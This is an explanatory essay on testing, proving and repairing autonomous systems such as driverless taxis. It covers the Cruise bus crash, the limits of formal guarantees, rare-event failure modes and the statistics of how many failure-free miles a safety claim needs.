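# Testing complex autonomous systems: what can be guaranteed, and what must be found and repaired

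## What autonomous systems are, and what testing, proof and repair mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions, without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Others include many mobile robots, some power-grid controllers and the software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, distinguish autonomous systems from automated ones by their surroundings. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone all day, but it is automated because its owners control everything it can meet and can therefore predict what it will do. A driverless taxi is autonomous because it gets a destination and works out the rest itself, on streets where nobody could write down a response to every situation beforehand.

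Engineers who want such a system to be acceptably safe can test it by running it, or a simulated copy, and watching for bad behaviour. They can also prove mathematically that some property always holds, as long as a stated model of the system and its surroundings is accurate. And they can repair the system after something has gone wrong.

Even very rare failures matter because the fleets are large. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*) and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). At that rate, a failure that occurs in one ride in a million would happen about every two weeks.

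### The loop of sensing, deciding and acting

A driverless taxi is travelling at 30 mph down a city street, and a bus is stopped in its lane ahead. The taxi has several kinds of sensor, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains what each contributes. Lidar, which times laser pulses, gives the shape and distance of the bus. Cameras pick up colours and lettering. Radar measures the bus's speed and still works in heavy rain or fog.

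Software merges these streams into a picture of the objects nearby, predicts where each will go and produces a trajectory, the path and speed the taxi will follow over the next few seconds. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate layer of software in the company's cars that checks the trajectory before the car follows it. The steering and brakes then carry out the trajectory, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

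Roboticists write this loop in a few symbols. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), the state, $s_t$, is the condition of the machine and its surroundings at time $t$. The sensors turn the state into an observation, $z_t = O(s_t)$, which is usually incomplete. The software keeps an estimate of the state, $b_t$, based on everything observed and done so far, and uses it to pick an action, $a_t = \pi(b_t)$, where the policy, $\pi$, is the rule for choosing actions. The next state is $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$, so the action helps determine both the next state and the next observation.

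If the taxi is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) with the bus 25 metres ahead, and it brakes at once at 6 metres per second squared, it stops after 15 metres, with 10 to spare. If it waits one second before braking, it has 11.6 metres left and hits the bus at about 14 mph. The delay also changes what the taxi senses. The bus fills more of the camera image, the gap in the next lane may have closed, and a driver behind may have started to brake. A test that feeds the software a recording of another driver's well-timed approach never exposes it to the results of its own delay.

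An open-loop test runs the software on recordings. In a closed-loop test, the software's own actions help determine what it senses next. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users, or the ability to recover from a mistake.

The two kinds of test can give very different results, even for an ordinary turn at a junction. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared how research driving models handled turns in both. On recorded frames, four of the models planned 86–95% of the turns successfully. When the same four drove through photorealistic simulators, they completed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was laxer. Replays of the human drives passed 88–100%. Small errors of direction caused many of the failures. Rotating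 the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction, towards whichever side the model handled badly, made three models fail roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they otherwise completed, while shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused almost no failures.

Gao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with two research models, in which UniAD hit a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in 89% of runs and VAD did so in 93%. These models lack the extra layers of a commercial taxi, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a Waymo car fails.

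Open-loop scores help rank models, but they do not give a failure rate for any model. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 between models' open-loop and closed-loop scores. It also describes a "snowball effect", in which deviations that are harmless over four seconds grow over a drive of several minutes. The paper adds that drivers in a recording never react, so a lane change that cuts somebody off can look safe.

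### A crash, and the words for describing it

On 23 March 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company backed by General Motors, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the taxi's software detected both sections at first. Then the bus pulled out into the taxi's lane, and its rear section hid the front. The software kept predicting that the hidden front was moving forward and that the rear would follow, but the bus was slowing down. The taxi braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Nobody was hurt.

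A fault is a defect in a system's design, code, training or data. Here it was a flaw, introduced in a release on 12 January, in how the software predicted the movement of articulated vehicles. A failure occurs when the system does something it must not do, in this case the collision. The field's standard definitions, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, place an error between the two. An error is a wrong internal state, such as a predicted position that the bus never reached. Many errors pass without causing a failure. Cruise's fault lay dormant for ten weeks because only an unusual sequence of events could trigger it. Both sections of the bus had to be visible, then the front section had to disappear, and then the bus had to slow down close to the taxi within a few seconds.

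Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Under this definition, someone has to judge which defect caused the error, and that judgment can be wrong.

A failure mode is a class of failures that share a cause or pattern. For example, braking late behind an articulated bus whose front is out of sight is a failure mode, and the crash was one instance of it.

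Calling the crash a failure assumes that the taxi broke a rule. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Cruise wrote that it did not expect its cars to run into the back of a city bus under any conditions, which is a simple specification. Other specifications set a rate, such as Leahy and colleagues' example of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways.

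Daylight and major highways, at the end of that example, describe an operating domain, the conditions in which the makers intend the system to work. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain". BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British Standards Institution's vocabulary, mentions limits on environment, geography, time of day, traffic and type of road. For example, a taxi service might exclude snow. Cruise could not reasonably have excluded articulated buses, since its taxis met them every day.

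Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the specification and the system are right for the real world. Pezzè and Young (2008), in *Software Testing and Analysis*, offer a handy way to keep these apart: an analysis of requirements describes the problem, whereas a specification describes a proposed solution. Verification compares the system with the solution, and validation goes back to the problem. Suppose the stopped vehicle ahead is on fire, a case that Waymo raises, and the lane beside it is clear. A taxi that drives past at a legal speed, with a proper gap, could satisfy every line of a specification about lanes and gaps. It would pass verification. Validation ought to reveal that nobody wrote a line about fire. (Companies use the words loosely. Waymo calls the checking layer in its cars a "validation layer", though checking trajectories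 against fixed limits and traffic laws is verification by these definitions.)

Exposure is the number of miles, hours or encounters over which somebody counts failures. By the time of the crash, Cruise's taxis had driven more than a million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Cruise knew of no other collision from this cause. This is weaker evidence that the failure was rare than the mileage suggests, because the faulty release dated only from January and any earlier miles are not evidence about it. The exposure that matters most for this failure is the number of times a taxi met an articulated bus that hid its own front and then slowed down, and that number was probably small.

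Counting crashes per mile driven works well enough for crashes in general. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas.

Cruise also used simulation to conclude that similar collisions were extremely unlikely. Any such conclusion must account for the simulation gap, the difference between what a simulator shows and what happens in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues trace the gap to many separate mismatches, including friction, worn parts, imperfect sensors, and people, whom simulators tend to reduce to preset movements and basic reactions. They measure the effect on a given policy as $|J_{sim}(\pi) - J_{real}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the policy's average score in each world. A small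 difference in score can mean a large difference in safety. If a taxi stops in time on 99.9% of simulated approaches and 99.5% of real ones, the scores differ by only 0.4 percentage points, but the real taxi crashes five times as often.

A repair is a change to the system or its operating domain that is meant to remove a failure mode. Cruise changed the system by installing new software on all the affected vehicles on 25 March, two days after the crash. Cruise counted 300 such vehicles at the time of the crash. It could also have changed the domain, for instance by temporarily keeping its taxis off the bus routes.

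### Two strategies

One strategy is to show before release that the system behaves correctly, using proofs where a mathematical model is good enough and tests or simulations elsewhere. Dawson, in *Breaking things so you don’t have to*, starts from the premise that engineers must be able to verify that a system is safe before they deploy it where lives depend on it, ideally without the risk and expense of real-world testing. Leahy and colleagues also want to be able to verify these systems before they reach daily life. This approach lets engineers learn about a system without anyone getting hurt, but its coverage is limited. A proof covers only what its model contains, and the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) argues that normal testing cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system might have to make a decision.

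The other strategy is to accept that some failures will get through, and to get very good at finding and repairing them. *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) made this case for internet services. Availability, the share of time for which a service works, is $A = \mathrm{MTTF}/(\mathrm{MTTF}+\mathrm{MTTR})$, where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR the mean time to recovery. Availability depends only on the ratio of the two, so halving the recovery time improves it as much as doubling the time to failure. Recovery time is also much easier to measure, because a recovery may take only a few hours, while checking a claim that disks last 120 years takes many disk-years of operation. For a taxi fleet, the nearest equivalent to recovery time is the repair window, the time from the first occurrence of a failure mode to a working repair across the whole fleet. Cruise's repair window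 was two days, if the update worked as the company reported.

The analogy with internet services is limited. Recovery in Fox's sense often means a restart, which can leave the fault in place. Fox can also reasonably compare one 280-minute eBay outage with a six-minute outage every week, because lost minutes are interchangeable, but injuries and deaths can't be traded off this way. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo executive points out that physical AI has no refresh button.

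In practice companies and regulators mix the two strategies. Waymo, for example, repairs its system continually. Software flags poor driving on the road, the company generates better alternatives as training data, and a simulator tests the result. Waymo releases the new version only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

The first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which a UN forum approved in June 2026, contain a similar mixture. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and then keep monitoring its performance on the road. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely on monitoring in service and on the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

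### The order of the work

Someone who has to make the taxi acceptably safe, or judge whether it is, starts by stating the claim, for instance that it will hit stopped vehicles less often than human drivers do on the same streets. Then they check how much evidence they already have. For rare failures there is usually too little, so they search for failures, mostly in simulation. MIT News describes a search algorithm, which Dawson worked on with Chuchu Fan, that finds a range of likely failures and suggests repairs. If part of the system is simple enough to model well, such as the calculation of a safe following distance, engineers can try to prove that it always behaves correctly. While the taxi drives, a runtime monitor checks for signs of a failure. When it raises an alarm, the taxi switches to a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour such as pulling over.

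After a failure, engineers diagnose it, repair it and check the repair. Avižienis and colleagues set out the same sequence for faults found during development, and call for repeating the whole verification after each correction in case it has broken something else. Then somebody has to decide whether the taxis can start service, stay in service, or keep to fewer streets. That decision depends on how much the makers should show beforehand and how much they can leave to repair. Real projects rarely go through these steps once and in order. Everyone may have to start again after a single crash if the original claim never covered what happened.

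## Why correct behaviour in the open world cannot be guaranteed

### A guarantee is a conditional

Every guarantee about an autonomous system is conditional. A proof can show that a property holds if the model of the system is accurate, the assumptions about its surroundings hold and the specification is right. It cannot show that those conditions are true of an actual system, such as a taxi driving on a city street.

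The taxi that braked from 30 mph with a stopped bus 25 metres ahead needed only 15 metres to stop. That distance comes from the formula $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ is a constant rate of braking, in that case 6 metres per second squared. If oil on the road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, the taxi needs 30 metres and hits the bus at about 12 mph. The formula is still correct, but the assumption about grip is false. That assumption can be false even on a dry day, because of hazards such as the spilled liquids, oil and sand that the engineer Phil Koopman mentions in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*.

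If the proof itself is sound, a failure can happen only when at least one of the conditions is false. So

$$P(\text{failure}) \le P(\text{model wrong}) + P(\text{assumption false}) + P(\text{specification wrong}).$$

The proof rules out every other way to fail, which is valuable, but the terms on the right still have to come from evidence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, defines its guarantees relative to a safety specification and a "world model", which describes what would happen as a result of the system's actions.

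The conditions can fail even for pure software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that had machine-checked proofs. The bugs were where the proved parts met everything else, including in the specifications. Eight months of searching found none in the proved protocols themselves.

An unconditional guarantee would need every term on the right to be zero. There are several arguments that this is impossible, some much better than others.

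### Too many cases to try one by one

Suppose a traffic scene has 20 parameters, such as the taxi's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the angle of the sun, and each can take 10 values. That makes $10^{20}$ possible scenes. A simulator that tested a million scenes a second would need $10^{14}$ seconds, or about 3 million years, to test them all.

This rules out testing every case separately, but testers can group cases instead. The stopping-distance formula does something similar: it covers buses of every colour at every hour of the day, because colour and time don't appear in it. If only 5 of the 20 parameters affect the taxi's behaviour, 100,000 cases remain, and the same simulator finishes them in a tenth of a second.

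Somebody has to decide which parameters matter, and that decision is an assumption. Koopman gives an example of how it can go wrong. A self-driving taxi approaches a person who has a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the taxi should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding a portable sign, the taxi should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A tester who grouped scenes by the objects in them would put these two together, test only one, and not find out whether the taxi handles the other correctly.

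Testers often reduce the number of tests by covering combinations of only two parameters at a time. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs. With ten values each, that gives only 19,000 pairs of values to cover, and each test covers 190 of them. But this method can miss failures that require three conditions at once, such as Cruise's crash with the articulated bus.

### No single method for every program

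Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, applies to properties of what a program does, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will ever perform some forbidden action. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the example of opening a safe. For any program, we can build a new one that first runs the original, with its access to the safe blocked, and then opens the safe. The new program opens the safe exactly when the original finishes, so a checker that always worked could tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that. Pérez-Acle also describes a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not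 the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

A taxi also has a speed and a position, which change continuously. A hybrid automaton is a model that combines a set of modes, such as cruising and braking, with quantities that change at some rate in each mode. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998; earlier version 1995) examines when an algorithm can always work out whether such a model can reach a bad state. In one of the paper's examples, the water level in a tank falls by 2 to 4 centimetres a second when a valve is in one position and rises by 1 to 3 when it is in the other. If the level starts at 50 centimetres, after five seconds of falling it is between 30 and 40.

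An algorithm exists that always gives an answer for models of this kind, under two restrictions. The model must never compare quantities that have different ranges of rates, and it must give a quantity a fresh value whenever its range of rates changes. These limits are severe. The water level in a real tank, for example, doesn't jump to a new value when the valve turns, so an accurate model of the tank would break the second restriction. Relaxing the restrictions even slightly makes the problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it for every model in the class. For example, models that contain only clocks are decidable, but adding a single stopwatch, a clock that can pause, makes the problem undecidable. A taxi that adds up the seconds it has spent waiting at a junction contains a stopwatch.

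Both results rule out any single method that works for all systems, but they leave open the possibility of a proof about a particular taxi. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to advanced AI and concludes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of such a system is undecidable. This is right about a checker that must judge every possible system, but it goes too far as a claim about one system, which either has the property or lacks it, and somebody may find a proof.

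A proof may not exist within the engineers' chosen proof system. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook of $n$ bits leaves out a safe program of about $n$ bits, and *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a related limit for sufficiently complex individual cases. The finite memory of real computers doesn't help much. It makes every question about them decidable in principle, but a machine with $m$ bits of memory has $2^m$ states, and at 300 bits that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

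Engineers can, however, write a program in a restricted form that makes its safety easy to check, and reject anything the checker cannot handle. Pérez-Acle cites a checker for extensions to an operating system's kernel that works this way, though it rejects some safe programs. The hard cases also seem to be unusual. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one whose status Pérez-Acle could settle. Random short programs are a poor stand-in for driving software, but the result suggests that undecidability is a problem mainly when somebody designs a program to defeat the checker. It is probably the least troubling of these arguments for someone building a self-driving taxi.

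### Missing rules and undefined words

Suppose a specification requires a taxi to stop where it is whenever it meets a situation it cannot handle safely, and also requires it never to hold up an ambulance. Both rules are reasonable, but they can conflict. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out that a vehicle that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can get in the way of emergency vehicles. If the taxi meets a situation it cannot handle in a narrow street, with an ambulance behind it, it cannot obey both rules.

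If the engineers wrote down both rules, the proof would fail, and they would have to decide which rule takes priority. Writing down only the rule about stopping would be worse, because the proof would succeed even though the ambulance would have to wait.

Leahy and colleagues expect this difficulty to be general, because what seems obviously reasonable to people is very hard to turn into a list of requirements. Some requirements can still be stated well, such as "Do not run into the back of a stopped bus." But a proof that a system meets its requirements cannot show that one is missing from the list.

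Even a complete list of rules would contain words that have no exact definition. Leahy and colleagues give the example "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". In a driverless taxi, a neural network that learned from examples typically decides what counts as a pedestrian. Engineers train a network for this because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. *Verification challenges of autonomous systems*, a blog post from the testing-tool company Foretellix, quotes a remark that such networks have no specification, only a record of past performance.

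Gaps in a system's training data can be hard to guess. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, shows a person whom the software missed because of a nearby light pole.

A network is a mathematical function, so people can prove some things about it, such as that small changes to a particular image leave its answer the same. They cannot prove that it detects every pedestrian, because that statement cannot be expressed mathematically. A guarantee therefore has to assume that the network's output is accurate enough. For example, if the network reports the pedestrian's position to within half a metre, the taxi stops in time. Most of the risk is that the network does not meet this condition.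 Learned models that predict what will happen next have the same problem. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that accurate prediction alone does not show that such a model is safe, since its remaining errors can lead to unsafe decisions.

### People, other machines and change

A taxi at 30 mph needs 15 metres to stop, even if it brakes at once. If somebody steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead, no software can stop the taxi in time. To stop within one metre, it would have to drive at less than 8 mph. Any guarantee at normal speeds therefore depends on an assumption about pedestrians, such as that they rarely step out at the last moment.

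The taxis may also cause people to stop behaving as the engineers assumed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* raises the possibility that human drivers will become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, in which case an earlier safety assessment might no longer hold. Drivers would have a reason to do this if they learned that a taxi always gives way.

Machines that each pass verification alone can still fail together. Suppose two delivery robots meet at a narrow gap, and each must wait while another robot needs to go through. Both will wait for ever. A proof about one machine has to rely on assumptions about the other, and if different companies built them, their assumptions may be incompatible.

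A guarantee can also lapse when the software or its environment changes. Koopman (2025) warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that every software update and every change in the operating environment can invalidate earlier experience. Software updates are easier to handle with proofs, because engineers know when they have changed the software and can run the proof again. Most changes to a street happen without notice to the engineers. Koopman lists Halloween, foot races and the first day of school among the local events that affect driving. A guarantee that held in August can therefore lapse when school starts in September, even if the taxi has not changed.

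### A few common failure modes or thousands of rare ones

Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations where drivers must give way to fighter jets. Engineers could deal with either case fairly easily once they had thought of it, but the worry is how many such cases there are.

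Koopman's 2018 talk compares two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles on average, and its makers drive it for a billion test miles and repair every failure mode they see. If there are $N$ failure modes, and each occurs at random $\lambda$ times per mile, the failure rate that remains after $T$ miles is

$$R(T) = N\lambda e^{-\lambda T}.$$

| | Few common failure modes | Many rare failure modes |
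|---|---|---|
| Number of failure modes | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of each one | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between failures at the start | 1 million | 1 million |
| Average sightings of each one in testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of failure modes seen in testing | almost all | about 1% |
| Miles between failures after repairs | more than 20 billion | 1.01 million |

Testing and repair work well for common failure modes, but finding and repairing about a thousand rare faults makes the car only 1% better. Ten billion miles of testing would increase the distance between failures to only 1.1 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives roughly 50 million miles a quarter, and at that rate it would encounter a particular one of these rare failure modes about once in 500 years.

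According to the "heavy tail" argument, each rare event adds a negligible amount of risk, but together rare events make up a large share of it. Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that simply driving and fixing each failure might never make autonomous cars acceptably safe. The cars would also need to recognise unfamiliar situations and cope with them.

How much this matters depends on how many failure modes a single repair removes, which the comparison leaves out. Suppose that the 100,000 rare ones come in families of 100, and that one repair fixes a whole family. Each family then turns up about once every billion miles, and after a billion test miles the car goes 2.7 million miles between failures. With families of 1,000, the rare case becomes identical to the common one. So it again matters whether the disco ball and the fighter jet have anything in common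 that engineers can fix once. Koopman's slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", which seems fair. In the more recent essay, Koopman is gloomier about catching enough rare events, but adds that the remaining risk only has to be acceptable and that the aim was never to catch them all.

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng argued that when a dangerous event is rare and the driving environment involves a great many variables, most of the data contain almost no information about that event. This "curse of rarity" arises even if there is only one kind of dangerous event, so it does not depend on the shape of the tail.

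They show what this does to learning. A neural network learns by repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its parameters, from a batch of examples. Suppose that ordinary driving contributes nothing useful to the gradient on average, only noise. Let $r = -\log_{10} P$, where $P$ is the probability that an example shows a critical event. Then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \ge 10^{r}\,\sigma^2_{\text{critical}},$$

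where $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance of the estimate from all the data and $\sigma^2_{\text{critical}}$ is the variance when the calculation ignores the ordinary driving. For a one-in-a-million event, $r$ is 6 and the estimate is at least a million times noisier. (The proof also assumes that the size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether the event is critical, which Liu and Feng expect to be roughly true mainly at the start of training.) Existing methods for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios below a thousand to one, whereas in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. And the problem gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer critical events to learn from.

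Rare events are a problem for proofs as well. Liu and Feng note that formal methods depend on assumptions, such as a limit on how far the real car can depart from its model, and that these assumptions are hard to check against all the rare events that might violate them.

### Choosing conditions that will hold

The best defence of guarantees is that, even if most of this is true, engineers can choose the conditions a guarantee covers. They can narrow the operating domain until they understand it, and make their assumptions so pessimistic that real conditions seldom violate them.

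In the bus example, if the tyres can slow the taxi by only 3 metres per second squared and the brakes take half a second to respond, the taxi's speed $v$, in metres per second, must satisfy $0.5v + v^2/6 \le 25$ for it to stop within 25 metres. This limits it to about 24 mph. At that speed it will stop in time on a dry, wet or oily road, as long as the tyres provide at least the assumed grip. This is quite a strong reply to the heavy tail. There may be thousands of strange causes, but many of them act through a few effects, such as reduced grip, so a pessimistic assumption about the effect also covers causes that nobody has thought of.

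Henzinger and colleagues note that their simple models can approximate more complicated movement in the same conservative way. Engineers draw an envelope around everything the real system might do, and if the envelope contains no bad state, the system can't reach one. This method can raise false alarms, because the envelope may contain bad states that the real system would never reach.

A system's operating envelope is easier to define in a narrow domain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that engineers have built adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers, whose operating environment is known or controllable. The paper uses bridge-building as its model for progress. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring failures below 0.4% per decade. Engineers design a bridge for a stated load, with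 a margin, and don't promise that it will survive everything.

Stating a proof's assumptions is useful in itself. *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof of seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system), assumes, including that the hardware works correctly and, in one version, that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct. The project argues that because the list is exhaustive, people deciding whether to trust the system need to check only a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. Similarly, if a proof about a taxi assumes a certain level of grip, engineers know to measure the grip.

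Engineers may also become able to guarantee more of what a system learns. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to learned models whose error engineers can measure and use to decide how wide to make the envelope. But an error measured mostly on ordinary driving could be far smaller than the error in rare cases.

More pessimistic assumptions about braking make the taxi slower, and customers notice. If the taxi's makers also wanted to cover ice, where it might brake at perhaps 1 metre per second squared, the limit would fall to about 15 mph. They could exclude icy roads from the operating domain instead, but then they would need to know every winter morning which roads are icy.

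## Working out how much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

A pessimistic assumption about tire grip protects a self-driving taxi only if real roads seldom violate it, and proving that requires driving on them and counting the violations. Claims about the whole system, such as that a fleet of these taxis kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, also need evidence from the road. The simplest evidence is a long stretch of operation without a failure, and a short calculation shows how long it must be.

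### The rule of three

Suppose failures happen at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The number of failures in $n$ miles then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of $\lambda n$, so the probability of exactly $k$ failures is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda n}(\lambda n)^k}{k!}.$$

A taxi that fails at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile has a probability of $e^{-\lambda n}$ of driving $n$ miles without a failure. This probability is 5% when $\lambda n = \ln 20$, or almost exactly 3, so it is below 5% for any failure rate above $3/n$. Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound on the rate.

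A 95% confidence bound means that a taxi with a worse failure rate would rarely produce such a good record. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that this taxi's rate is below the bound. Working out that probability also requires a prior opinion about how good the taxi is likely to be.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the rule to the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough.

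In aviation, the usual target for a catastrophic failure of a flight-control system is $10^{-9}$ per hour of flight. The rule of three then requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for a thousand aircraft.

All of this assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the claim covers. If half the test miles are on roads where the failure could never happen, only the other half count toward the claim.

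### When a failure does occur

A test can continue after a failure, but it then needs more miles. With $k$ failures in $n$ miles, the upper bound on the failure rate is $m/n$, where $m$ is the Poisson mean that gives a 5% probability of $k$ or fewer failures. The bound is $4.74/n$ for one failure, $6.30/n$ for two and $7.75/n$ for three. To meet the limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet needs 275 million miles with no deaths, 435 million with one or 578 million with two.

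Testers have to choose the stopping point beforehand. Suppose they instead stop at 275 million miles if nobody has died, and otherwise continue to 435 million and pass the taxi if there has been only one death. A taxi whose death rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

A taxi that is only somewhat safer than the limit will probably fail the zero-death test. If its death rate is 20% below the limit, there will be 2.4 deaths on average over 275 million miles, and the chance of no deaths is only 9%. If its rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. So driving 275 million miles without a death is a realistic target only for a taxi that is far safer than the limit.

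### Showing a modest improvement

Kalra and Paddock also worked out how many miles it would take to show that a taxi with a death rate 20% below the human rate is safer. With 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test succeeds, it would take about 11 billion miles, or around 500 years for the same 100 cars.

Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the taxis about 99. The gap is 25 deaths. But the taxis' count would vary by about 10 in either direction by luck alone (the standard deviation of a Poisson count is the square root of its mean), so a much shorter test could easily miss the difference. If $H$ is the human rate and $A$ is the improvement as a fraction, the distance is approximately

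$$n = \frac{(1-A)\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{A^2 H}.$$

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 95% confidence and the 80% chance of success. Because $A$ is squared, small improvements take far more miles to demonstrate than large ones. A 50% improvement takes about 1.1 billion miles, whereas a 5% improvement takes 215 billion, which Kalra and Paddock call "almost ludicrous".

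Even these figures are based on a known, fixed human fatality rate. But that rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a self-driving taxi that is safer than today's drivers might not be safer than the drivers on the road when the test ends.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. That still seems right, although fleets are now far larger. At its recent pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo covers 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, but only because its taxis are already in service and passengers are paying for the miles.

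### One failure in a billion hours

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also examined alternatives, including reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures as engineers remove bugs. They found that these models would still need impractically long tests to establish failure rates this low.

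Another idea is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can keep working when the other fails. If each version fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights. But if the second version also fails on one in a thousand of the flights where the first fails, both fail once in 100 million flights, a hundred times as often. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that measuring how often two versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system.

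Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Somebody who starts with no strong opinion about a system, and then sees it run for $t$ hours without a failure, should give it a probability of

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

of running for another $s$ hours without one. After 1,000 hours, the chance of surviving 1,000 more is 50%, and the chance of surviving a million more is about 0.1%. Anyone who ends up confident of the million hours must have been nearly that confident at the start. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence too, such as good development practice and experience with earlier products, and found that these could not close such a large gap.

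Regulators certify aircraft with a target failure rate of $10^{-9}$, but they don't ask for a measured failure rate for the software. They rely mostly on evidence that the developers worked carefully and checked everything. The safety record of airliners suggests that this works well in aviation, but that record doesn't measure the failure rate of any one program.

### What earlier evidence buys

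Engineers usually have some evidence about a car's safety before road testing begins, such as proofs about some components, millions of simulated encounters or experience with an earlier model. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this evidence without claiming to know more than it supports. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), by Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, developed the method further for driverless cars.

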